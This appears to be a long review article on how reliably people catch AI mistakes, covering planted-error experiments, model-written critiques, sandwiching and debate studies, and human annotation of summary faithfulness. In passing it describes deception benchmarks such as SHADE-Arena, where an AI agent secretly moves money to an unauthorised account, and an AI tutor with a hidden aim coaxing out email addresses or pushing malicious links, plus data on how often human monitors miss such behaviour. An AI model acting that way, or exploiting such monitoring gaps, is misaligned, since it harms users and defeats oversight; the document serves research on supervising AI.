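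There is no detection rate for visible defects to compare with the 39% for silent ones, because a comment beside the failed check explained the problem and participants could not hand the code over until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This might mean that people relax after a single success, but the second group contained only six people, and the overall fix rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

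In EduPanel, experts scored videos, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. They made the harmful change, moving towards a planted error, in only about 11 of 312 judgements. They revised their scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own, but an expert who has already scored a video usually has no reason to change that score after seeing a bad one from the AI.

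The experts' reluctance to revise their scores also limited how much they gained from good AI scores. Where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, seeing it reduced the experts' average error only from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The protection against bad scores depended on the experts scoring the videos before they saw the AI's scores. If the AI's score had stood unless someone objected, more than half of the planted errors would have remained.

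### Help from model-written criticisms

Researchers hope that models that point out flaws will let people supervise work they could not judge alone. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw eight model-written criticisms of a misleading summary found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who saw none. The assisted raters did not seem to accept whatever the model suggested, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

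McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on code with planted bugs, then tested it on natural bugs that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and in blind comparisons other contractors preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. But the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

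CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints far more often than people did. Contractors reduced these false alarms by deleting some of its comments, so the combined reviews fell in between. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic catch more bugs by having it make more claims, but then more of the claims were spurious, and they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. A human rater faces the same trade-off when setting a threshold for reporting errors.

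The critics gave no significant help on the competitive programming problems, where people needed it most. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was lopsided. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, whereas the critic, an early version, had one attempt at each solution. More computing power for the critic might have changed the result, but they did not test this.

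A critic can only help with flaws that it can put into words, and Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how many flaws it leaves out. For each question, they generated two answers and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the same model estimated the probability that each answer was flawed, and the researchers chose the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious criticism.

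For summaries, the model's probabilities picked better answers than its criticisms did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express as criticisms, but the probabilities may also have relied on clues unrelated to any flaw, such as a writing style typical of careless authors. A logic puzzle showed the same gap, but on addition and reading comprehension tasks the criticisms picked better answers. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify whether code contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

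OpenAI, where both groups worked, later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The post describes a newer code reviewer that can look through a whole repository and run code. Developers can set it to report only the most serious and certain problems or as many as possible. With those tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. These results cover only the AI reviewer, and programmers who read its comments might still overlook or dismiss the correct ones.

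### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Detection rates for planted errors depend on which errors the experimenters choose. Saunders and colleagues asked for flaws that would be hard to detect, and McAleese and colleagues told contractors to check that a language model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Experimenters cannot always tell how hard their errors are to detect. Dissanayake and colleagues saw no sign in their pilot sessions that one silent defect would be nine times as likely to be fixed as another.

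Screening can also make planted errors easier to detect. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but excluded 8 because the experts disagreed too much about the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. One video contained an unplanted error that also required outside knowledge to spot. Its narrator said that DNA replicates in the first stage of meiosis, but this happens before meiosis begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they did not know enough biology to judge.

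McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones, and more severe on average. But a rater had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, which makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are. Raters had certainly missed others. CriticGPT reported problems in some ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, and in 24% of these cases a contractor who saw the criticism agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to. Even so, planted bugs may well be harder to catch than the natural bugs people find and easier than the ones they miss.

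Planted errors can also fall on different questions from a model's own mistakes, which tend to be on questions that people find hard too. In the know-or-defer model, a rater who knows 40% of the answers will catch 40% of planted errors if they are spread evenly over all the questions. The same rater caught only 10% of the newer model's own mistakes, because most of those were on questions the rater could not answer. As a model improves on the questions raters can answer, a test with evenly spread errors will overstate detection more.

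*FindTheFlaws* avoids some of this by including both natural and planted errors. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Some contain models' own mistakes on questions selected because models got them wrong, and others contain flaws that a model inserted on request and people then reviewed. The annotations identify the error in each flawed solution, so an experimenter can tell whether a rater who rejected the solution had found the flaw.

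The datasets also come with expert baselines, and on some tasks the experts outperformed the best models tested in 2025. One baseline comes from the clinician who checked the answers to medical exam questions. This clinician's detection and false alarm rates were almost the same as those of EduPanel's experts, but that is probably a coincidence, and one clinician's results are weak evidence about clinicians in general. Most of the flaws are serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion, so the datasets are less suited to testing whether people notice small mistakes in otherwise correct answers.

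Raters may also behave differently because they are in an experiment. Dong and colleagues warned their experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant who had failed a task said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly after that. Practice presumably explains some of the improvement. If suspicion explains the rest, false alarms should have risen too, but the researchers report no false alarm rate for the correct tasks.

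The frequency of errors is artificial too. Four of every six programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were defective, and Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores. About 59% of the EduPanel experts' flags were right, but with the same detection and false-alarm rates, most would have been wrong if errors had been as rare as in the earlier example of 20 in 1,000. The experts might also have caught a smaller share of such rare errors. Dissanayake and colleagues cite older automation research finding that people monitor a reliable system less closely, and a reviewer who has seen fifty good outputs in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully than someone who has just caught a mistake.

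## Raters judging answers beyond their own knowledge

Some experiments give people a model's real answers on subjects they have never studied and score their verdicts against an answer key, which is more realistic than planting errors. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, so someone who knows nothing about the subject gets a quarter or half of them right by guessing.

### Lack of knowledge or lack of effort

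A rater who misses an error may not know enough, or may not have tried hard enough. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) separated these causes in *GPQA*, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People with similar qualifications in other fields scored only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

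The non-experts had time, web access and years of practice at reading difficult material, and people with the same training did far better in their own subject, so laziness is a poor explanation for their low score. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

*GPQA* probably understates how much the web helps non-experts, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and non-experts got wrong. It also tests answering questions rather than checking a model's answers. A non-expert who sees a model's reasoning has specific claims to look up, which might help or might mislead. Still, it compares specialists and non-experts on the same questions, which few studies do. With only two levels of expertise, it can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the gap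 between a rater's knowledge and the question grows.

### Deferring to the model on everything else

The most encouraging result comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which tested a design called sandwiching. In this design, the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts' answers are used only for scoring.

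Participants answered questions either from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, or from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. QuALITY participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with a language model, and later answered a different 100 questions without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
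|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the plain model by about 18 percentage points on both tasks, and beat the best prompting method by about 10. But Bowman and colleagues hired only five people per task, and dropped one from each because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and so did not need the model. The exclusions were reasonable, but they removed the people whom assistance was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

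The model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. For 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Participants did better than a model that knew as much as they did, and they reported cross-examining it, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation for part of the MMLU gain, that participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model otherwise. They found in the transcripts that longer conversations went with worse answers, with participants sending an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. In a replication by the original team, the averages were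 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

This evidence is indirect. Hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people use, so the pattern would appear even if cross-examination helped.

The accuracy figures fit know-or-defer well on MMLU. After a correction for guessing, people who score 57.2% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the model on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, the pair would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably weaker on the questions people did not know, while participants probably got better answers out of it than the plain prompt did. But the calculation shows that the pair could do this well without anyone detecting an error in an unfamiliar subject.

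On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below participants' accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. On this task, people could check the model's claims. Several asked it for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the story. They were doing real error detection, but the evidence could be found with a keyword search. Neither task varied the difficulty of the questions, so the results don't show how quickly this ability declines as difficulty rises.

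### When the model is wrong

If know-or-defer explains the MMLU result, the advantage should disappear on subjects that people know almost nothing about. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 online participants, each of whom answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants gave their own answer, chatted with the model for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer. In the instructions, the researchers told them that the model was right most of the time and passed on the cross-examination techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

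Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Unlike the participants in the earlier experiment, they did worse than the model alone, whose direct answers scored 75%.

Participants were much less accurate when the model was wrong than when it was right. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. Where the model was right, the overall accuracy implies that they agreed with it about 82% of the time. In error-detection terms, this is a detection rate of 37.5% and a false alarm rate of about 18%, which give a d′ of about 0.6, roughly half that of the teaching experts in *EduPanel*.

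Participants scored below chance on the model's mistakes but still showed some ability to spot them. Guessing without regard to the model would catch about half of its mistakes, and always agreeing with it would catch none. Participants fell between the two, and they flagged wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones. But the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so they rejected more correct answers (about 100) than they corrected mistakes (72). A few of those rejections may have come from undecided participants, because a final estimate of exactly 50% counted as wrong.

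The 37.5% figure overstates how often participants detected the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations behind it. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer and given arguments for it. In another 12, the participant had apparently misclicked, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful from the conversation. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's mistakes, the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. There would have been fewer contradictions to find if the model's wrong answers had been consistent with each other.

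Before the chat, half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each option, intended to stop them from settling on one side too soon. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement was not significant in the planned test. Their probability estimates were worse, because the other group was more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right. A £6 bonus made no measurable difference.

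### Online research raised confidence in wrong answers

The participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up, so they may have lacked the means to catch mistakes. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task. Each freelancer worked through 48 two-option questions on the same kinds of subject and aimed to research each one online for 20 minutes, or about 16 hours in total. They recorded how likely they thought each option was before seeing a written answer from GPT-4, after seeing it, and after the research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

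Participants scored 74%, essentially the model's own accuracy. The half who also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check the model's answer, scored 73%. In the first wave of the experiment, this group did slightly but significantly worse than the group without the list. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

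On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information about which answers were right. Confidence in both also rose in the second wave, where people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer to a legal question may cite a real rule and define it correctly, but then apply it to facts it does not cover. A reader who looks up the rule and the definition finds both accurate, and each successful check makes the whole answer seem more reliable even though the reader has not checked the faulty step.

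Web research was useful to people who had no model's answer to confirm. A separate group of ten used web searches alone and scored 73% on average, so the questions were much easier to research than those in *GPQA*. If web research and the model are each right about three quarters of the time, combining them should beat either alone, unless both fail on the same questions or one merely replaces the other. Participants' scores suggest that the model's answer often replaced their own judgement. Anyone who agreed with GPT-4 on every question would have scored exactly 75%, and the scores of those who saw only its answer had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for those without AI. The best two people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had it, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the group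 without AI had only ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

Both experiments used one level of difficulty, so they cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as tasks get harder. They do show that people's accuracy can fall below chance when they judge a model's mistakes, and that more time does not necessarily help.

### A single adviser who is wrong half the time

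People have good reason to trust a model that is right 75% of the time. Other researchers removed that reason with a setup called consultancy, in which they assign an adviser one answer to argue for and a judge decides whether to believe it. The assigned answer is correct in half of the cases, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about stories they could not read. Advisers could read the stories and show the judges quotations. Judges were right 74% of the time with one human adviser, compared with 84% when two human advisers argued for opposite answers. To score 74% with one adviser, judges must have rejected nearly half of the wrong answers even if they accepted every correct one, so they had some ability to detect errors.

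Judges with a single adviser did worse when the adviser was a person than when it was a language model, which was less skilled at the task. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors with a single human adviser to the adviser concealing or obscuring relevant evidence, which they expected a more skilled adviser to do more. With two advisers, many of the errors came from mistakes by the honest one, which greater skill should reduce.

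Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the adviser's strength more directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whichever side the adviser was on, and the judges' accuracy fell. Some of the judges were language models, so the results are not only about people.

These results suggest that judges become less accurate as the adviser gets stronger. A judge who always agreed would score 50%. The questions themselves did not get harder, so the decline relates to the adviser's persuasive skill rather than to question difficulty. The decline may also be steeper than in ordinary use, where a model usually argues for its own best answer. When the adviser chooses its own side, a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the adviser, so a better adviser raises that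 judge's score. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and an up-to-date model in which a more complex procedure had beaten this simple arrangement.

### What people know that a stronger model does not

People can still improve on a model if they are right where it is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the people were stronger. Bowman and colleagues' participants did as well as the plain model on MMLU. Recchia and colleagues' first group started 20 points behind the model.

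Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, counted how often people were right where a newer model, GPT-5-mini, was wrong. They recruited 420 online workers with experience of evaluating AI and gave them questions from nine sources, including science exams, logic puzzles, long stories and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. The workers could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Xu and colleagues left out one source because GPT-5-mini answered 98% of its questions correctly. The table gives the results for the remaining 952 test questions. The human answer to each question is the majority vote of the workers who answered it.

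| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 390 | 266 |
| Model wrong | 85 | 211 |

The model correctly answered 82% of the questions that people got right, but only 56% of those they got wrong. This overlap between what people and the model get right makes know-or-defer less useful as models improve. People had the right answer for 85 of the model's 296 mistakes, or 29%, and some of those must have been lucky guesses. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, the combined score would have been 77.8%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

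No such method was available. Xu and colleagues used confidence ratings to decide when to replace the model's answer with the human one. Their best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in 952, far too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The rule switched to the human answer in only 9 of the 85 useful cases, because the model's confidence was fairly high in most of the others.

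Part of the human advantage came from being able to search the web, while Xu and colleagues tested the model on what it remembered. On questions that needed a fact from the web, people were right and the model wrong in 12 cases, all of them simple lookups such as the title of Catherine Deneuve's oldest film. Giving the model a search engine would probably remove much of that advantage. The gains may last longer where people recognise something the model overlooks. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed attempts to coax an email address out of a student, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links.

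Showing people the model's suggestions helped mainly when the model was right. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, new participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

| | People alone | People with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues read this as over-reliance, since participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model's main answer was wrong. However, accuracy did not fall on the model's mistakes, and may have risen slightly, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. The suggestions did little to help people catch errors, but they do not seem to have made people worse at it on average.

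Another method, which failed for a different reason, had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it had high confidence in and pass the rest to people. It scored zero on the transcripts that might contain deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the person checking never had to consider it.

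### Harder questions within the same experiment

Results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of people's accuracy on questions of different difficulty, though the researchers did not set out to measure this. From each source, they picked out the questions on which the model was least confident, usually the bottom tenth. The table compares individual workers' unassisted accuracy on all the test questions and on this harder subset.

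| Source | All test questions | Least confident subset | Answers in subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 58.5% | 31.7% | 60 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 51.5% | 35.4% | 48 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 24.0% | 20.3% | 138 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 38.3% | 36.1% | 36 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic) | 9.5% | 3.0% | 33 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 77.8% | 57.1% | 21 |
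| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 43.8% | 22.2% | 18 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 83.3% | 12 |

Accuracy fell for seven of the eight sources. Overall accuracy fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, partly because the subset contains more puzzles. With the same mix of sources in both columns, it would fall from about 39% to 28%. People therefore do worse on questions that a model is unsure about, even when the subject and format stay the same, which makes the model's confidence a poor guide to where people can help.

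Several of these rows are unreliable. Three people answered each question, so 18 answers come from only six questions. On *GPQA*, the correct answer was always the first option. Participants chose the first option about 38% of the time on *GPQA* and 21% of the time on other multiple-choice questions, and nobody can tell how much of that was knowledge rather than a habit of clicking the top option. Rein and colleagues' 34% is the better baseline for non-experts. Most of the rows also measure how well people answer questions, not how well they judge a model's answers.

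The deception transcripts are the exception, because participants judged an AI system's behaviour directly. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an office task and may secretly do something harmful alongside it, such as moving money to an unauthorised account. Participants answered yes or no to whether its behaviour was suspicious, and were right only 43.8% of the time. Because the researchers aimed for two deceptive transcripts for every harmless one, someone who couldn't tell them apart and called about a third of them suspicious would get the same score. Participants may therefore have scored below 50% because they were reluctant to accuse the agent, not because their judgement was worse than chance.

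Two levels of difficulty are again too few to show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. The only other comparison so far that makes the problems harder while keeping the kind of task fixed is McAleese and colleagues' side experiment on competitive programming, where accuracy fell sharply. Comparing the separate studies in this section does not show how accuracy changes with difficulty either. Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 75% on four-option exam questions, and Recchia and colleagues' scored 71% on two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban. Recchia's participants had an easier format, a more accurate model and less knowledge of the subject, so the difference between the two scores cannot be attributed to difficulty.

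## Human annotation of factual consistency in summaries

A summary is factually consistent, or faithful, if its source text supports everything it states. People can check a summary against its source, so a missed error is more often due to careless reading or a wrong inference than to a lack of knowledge, which may cause people to miss errors in answers outside their own field. Since 2019, researchers have had people label thousands of machine-written summaries for consistency, mainly to test automatic checkers. Other researchers later rechecked the labels and found many mistakes.

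### Checking a summary against its source

Suppose that a news report reads:

> A ferry with 84 passengers aboard ran aground near Oslo on Tuesday. The accident injured two people. The operator replaced the ferry's steering system in May, and investigators will examine whether it failed.

A model summarises it like this:

> A ferry carrying 84 passengers ran aground near the Norwegian capital on Tuesday, injuring four people. The operator has suspended the captain. Investigators say the new steering system failed.

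An annotator splits the summary into claims, looks for support for each one in the source, and then labels the claim and any error.

| Claim | Source | Label | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ferry with 84 passengers ran aground on Tuesday | The same | Supported | None |
| This happened near the Norwegian capital | Near Oslo | True, but needs outside knowledge | Extrinsic |
| Four people were hurt | Two were | Contradicted | Intrinsic |
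| The operator suspended the captain | Nothing | Unsupported | Extrinsic |
| Investigators say the steering failed | They will examine whether it did | Unsupported | Intrinsic |

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) distinguish extrinsic errors, which add information that is not in the source, from intrinsic errors, which alter information from the source or combine it wrongly. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary inconsistent.

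An annotator needs only one passage to show that a claim contradicts the source, but must search the entire source to show that a claim has no support. In a long text, they may overlook support that exists. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of passages that annotators had marked as errors and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked a claim as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. Annotators also miss errors through inattention. In an earlier set of annotations of the same material, roughly a third of the judgements came from people who had failed to spot a very prominent error included as an attention check.

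"The Norwegian capital" fails a strict check because the source never says that Oslo is the capital of Norway. But most annotators know that it is, and many will not notice that they are relying on their own knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a news article which mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary which says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will see these as the same fact, but another annotator may think the summary invented the claim. Annotation guidelines often don't specify how much outside knowledge is allowed, so both can believe they are following the instructions.

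Ding and colleagues gave such statements their own category and required annotators to cite a reliable web page for each one. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled were in this category, compared with 12% that were fabricated and about 3% that contradicted the source. GPT-5 made clear errors in 6% of its sentences, but another 16% depended on outside knowledge or the reader's interpretation. If other strong models follow this pattern, annotators will spend more of their time on disputed cases as models improve.

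### What agreement figures mean

Most annotation studies have no independent gold label, so they report how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree on most summaries by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

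For example, two annotators each flag 10 out of 100 summaries and agree on 90 of them. They must both have flagged 5 and both accepted 85, with each flagging another 5 alone. By chance, they would both flag 1% and both accept 81%, so pₑ is 0.82 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

If each annotator had flagged half of the summaries, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators, and alpha also handles ratings on a scale.

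A kappa of 0.44 is not enough to determine how many errors the annotators missed. The second annotator flagged half of the summaries that the first one flagged. If all their flags are correct and they miss errors independently, this suggests that each catches about half of the errors. About 20 summaries would then be inconsistent, and about 5 of them would have been missed by both annotators. But if only the 5 summaries that both flagged are inconsistent, each annotator caught every error and raised 5 false alarms. The same kappa is therefore compatible with detection rates of 50% and 100%. Annotators can also agree closely and still miss many errors if some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

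### The first protocols

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) introduced FactCC, an automatic checker. Its developers tried to collect test labels from crowd workers, but agreement and quality were too low, so they labelled 1,434 sentences themselves. They cite a similar result from the same year by Falke and colleagues, who needed 12 annotations per example to reach a kappa of 0.75.

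Later projects trained their annotators or made the task smaller. *TRUE* (2022), which converted eleven datasets to a common format, describes several of these projects. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had three annotators look for unsupported content in summaries of 500 news articles. The annotators had trained on two pilot studies, and their Fleiss's kappa was about 0.70. In QAGS (2020), annotators saw the summary one sentence at a time beside the article. FRANK (2021) added a detailed typology of errors and applied it to 2,250 summaries.

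In SummEval (2021), crowd workers and experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 on consistency and three other qualities. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) calculated an overall agreement (alpha) of 0.50 among the crowd workers and 0.58 among the experts. Although agreement within the two groups was similar, the crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowd workers presumably agreed about something other than what the experts were rating, such as how well a summary read.

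Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, used a more careful protocol for basketball reports that models had written from game statistics. Three crowd workers who had passed a screening test marked every error in each report. Each worker took 20 to 30 minutes on a 300-word report, and the total cost was about $30 per report. They found 1,214 errors in 60 reports, or about 20 per report.

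Thomson and Reiter then invited other teams to find the errors more cheaply. In the best entry, software highlighted possible errors and one person decided what to mark. The table shows the share of errors in the reference annotation that this person marked.

| Type of error | Example | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The wrong day or team | 92% |
| Number | 20 points instead of 10 | 86% |
| Context | A true statement that implies a player was on the other team | 75% |
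| Word | A player who "led" his team but did not | 68% |
| Not checkable | An average over the season so far | 24% |

People can check names and numbers directly against the statistics, but many word errors require a comparison or a judgement about meaning. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the word "led", because one player may score the most points while another plays better overall. The figure for uncheckable statements is low partly because the annotator seems to have rejected correct warnings from the software. The software alone had found half of these statements, but about four in five of its warnings of this type were wrong.

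Even careful annotators can disagree about how many errors are in a sentence they all consider wrong. One model-generated report credited a list of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic", a player who did not exist. Two annotators assumed the name referred to Goran Dragic and marked seven errors. The third assumed it referred to a different player and marked nine.

### Longer and subtler texts

Longer summaries should be harder to check, and Krishna and colleagues found in *LongEval* (2023) that people's judgements of them vary more. Judgements were more reliable when people rated individual sentences or claims instead of the whole summary. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) used this approach for summaries of scientific papers and reported relatively high agreement on summaries of medical papers. Across studies, though, agreement does not consistently fall as the source gets longer.

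| Study | Source text | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | News | 0.70 |
| DeFacto | News | 0.53 |
| TofuEval | Broadcast interviews | 0.42 |
| TofuEval | Council meetings | 0.34 |
| STORYSUMM | Short stories | 0.85 |
| FABLES | Books | 0.62 |

In *FABLES* (2024), annotators judged claims from summaries of whole books they had already read. Two books had a second annotator, who agreed with the first on 91.3% of claims, with a kappa of 0.62. If both annotators flagged claims equally often, these figures imply that each flagged about 13% of claims, and that when one flagged a claim, the other also did about two-thirds of the time. That agreement is impressive for entire books, but it was measured on only two, and most reviewers of a long document will not have read all of it beforehand.

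Agreement was lower for *TofuEval* (2024), which covers summaries of dialogue. The researchers therefore read the annotators' written explanations and removed flags they judged mistaken. This reduces false alarms but cannot recover errors that the annotators never flagged. Agreement was higher in *GenAudit* (2024), where annotators had to remove or replace the wrong words. Two annotators agreed on which words to change with a kappa of 0.63, although this is harder than agreeing that a summary contains an error somewhere.

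Limiting where an error can be also makes labels more reliable. In SummEdits, as *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes it, a language model modified faithful summaries, and a person then judged whether each modified version was still consistent. Because the original was faithful, any error must come from the modification.

Agreement also depends on the type of error. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) introduced DeFacto, a dataset of news summaries in which crowd workers marked and explained errors. The workers' agreement on whether a summary contained an extrinsic error had an alpha of 0.56, compared with only 0.19 for intrinsic errors. An intrinsic error uses names and details that are in the source, so a reader who skims for familiar words will probably accept it. But some of the gap may come from workers who notice the same error and disagree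 about its type. Intrinsic errors may also be rarer, which lowers alpha for the same amount of disagreement.

### When annotators agree and are wrong

The high agreement on short stories was misleading. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 Reddit stories, had three language models summarise each one, and asked different groups whether the summaries were faithful. A summary passed if at least three of a group's four members accepted it. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, and Upwork freelancers passed 64%. The researchers accepted 45% when they did the same task, or about 55% according to the agreed labels they report later.

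Subbiah and colleagues had three Upwork freelancers judge the factual consistency of every summary sentence and explain their objections. The freelancers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign that the labels were reliable. Three members of the research team also judged each summary to find out what the freelancers had missed, and discussed their disagreements until they settled on a label. In a separate test, three new freelancers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4.

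| Verdict of the first freelancers | Summaries | Flagged by researchers | Flagged with GPT-4's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flagged the same sentence ("easy") | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Two flagged the same sentence ("hard") | 21 | 11 | 16 |
| Accepted | 61 | 19 | 36 |

The last row follows from the accuracy figures that Subbiah and colleagues report. Some of those objections were to real errors that the freelancers had missed. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then stabs her and carves out her heart. The summary described someone who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the sentence-by-sentence check missed the error. It is obvious once pointed out, but to find it a reader has to notice that "Her heart was mine" also has a literal meaning.

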